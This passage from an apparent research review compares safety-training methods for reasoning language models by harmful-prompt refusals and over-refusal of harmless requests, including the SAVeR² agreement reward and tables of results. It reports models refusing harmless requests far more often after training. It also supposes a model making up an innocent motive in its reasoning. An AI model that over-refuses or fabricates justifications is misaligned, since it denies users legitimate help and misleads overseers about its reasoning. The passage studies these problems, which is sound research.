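| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both errors. Training on the same STAR-1 data made Qwen3-8B much more cautious but GPT-OSS-20B much less cautious. GPT-OSS-20B already had thorough safety training, and training it to imitate another model's reasoning may have overwritten some of that.

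RAPO made Qwen3-8B better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Before the added training, the model refused 13% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones, a gap of 7 points. After RAPO, it refused 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points. A general increase in refusals would not have widened the gap so much, so Ri and colleagues are too harsh on this model when they conclude that these training methods mostly trade one error for the other. On GPT-OSS-20B, though, five of the six methods narrowed the gap, and the sixth, *ThinkSafe*, left it almost unchanged.

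The rates are high because the prompts in both groups were deliberately hard. *ThinkSafe*'s own results look much better, partly because it averages three rates of harmful responses with one over-refusal rate. A method could cut each harmful-response rate by 20 points, raise over-refusal by 30 points, and still improve the average by 7.5 points.

Ri and colleagues' measure also has a limitation, because it counts any harmful prompt that a model didn't refuse as a failure. A safe completion that gave only general information would count against the model, even though OpenAI's graders would have passed it.

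### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, proposed nearly the reverse of Kim and Kumar's remedy. They penalise harmful reasoning and reward a model when its reasoning about safety agrees with its answer. On harmful prompts the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{agreement}} + R_{\text{useful}}.$$

The four terms reward assessing the request explicitly, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and refusing with constructive advice. GPT-4o scores all four. On harmless prompts that look suspicious, the method rewards concluding that the request is fine, acting on that conclusion and answering well. It also adjusts conflicting gradients to protect skill at mathematics and coding, whereas Chen and colleagues did so to address over-refusal.

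Sun and colleagues removed the terms one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the agreement term, safety on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 93.2%, and a score for the safety of the reasoning fell from 78.0 to 47.9. Removing the term for harmless content caused a larger drop in WildJailbreak safety, to 66.4%. These tests didn't measure over-refusal, so the agreement term's effect on it is unknown.

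For the method as a whole, they did measure both errors. The table gives averages over three sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones, for models built on a small version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
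| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding rewards for harmless prompts more than halved over-refusal and lowered the safety score by about three points. This is the best balance in the table, and it again shows that training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones helps. But the model still refuses harmless requests almost five times as often as it did before safety training. SafeChain is the only method here that reduced both errors, and the model trained with it still responded unsafely to about 40% of harmful prompts.

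Rewarding agreement between a response's reasoning and its answer also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is sound or that the model treats the same request consistently. If a model makes up an innocent motive for a request and then answers it, the reasoning agrees with the answer, so only the other reward terms would penalise the response. A model could also classify a request as harmful and refuse it on one attempt, then classify it as harmless and answer it on the next, and earn the full agreement reward both times.

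### Average rates and decision flips

Nearly all of these results are average rates, which can't distinguish a consistent model from an inconsistent one. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of the time on a set of harmful prompts. One always refuses nine in ten of the prompts and always answers the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of refusing each prompt. If someone sends each prompt twice, the first model never changes its decision, but the second does so for about 18% of prompts. The first model needs training on the prompts it wrongly answers, while the second needs a larger gap between the rewards for refusing and answering, or a smaller $\beta$.

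Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring how consistently a model responds to repeated attempts at the same prompt. For a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, they report the share of single responses that were safe and a stricter score, which apparently requires several responses to the same prompt to be safe. After their training, the first score rose from 94.6% to 98.8% and the stricter one from 88.9% to 96.0%. The gap between the scores roughly halved, so the model probably became more consistent in refusing harmful prompts, as well as complying with them less often. There is no such figure for harmless prompts.

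Ri and colleagues' disagreement score measures changes on resampling while the early reasoning is held fixed. When a user asks again, the early reasoning is also new, and most of the remaining inconsistency could come from that.

None of the training studies measures how often a model's decision changes when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Tests with jailbreak prompts show whether a disguised request succeeds, which matters for misuse, but not whether two ordinary phrasings from a nurse or a chemistry student would get the same treatment. Yuan and colleagues began with this problem. They had four responses from every model to each of about 9,000 prompts, enough to count how often a model's decision changed between responses to the same prompt, before and after safe-completion training, but they reported only averages.
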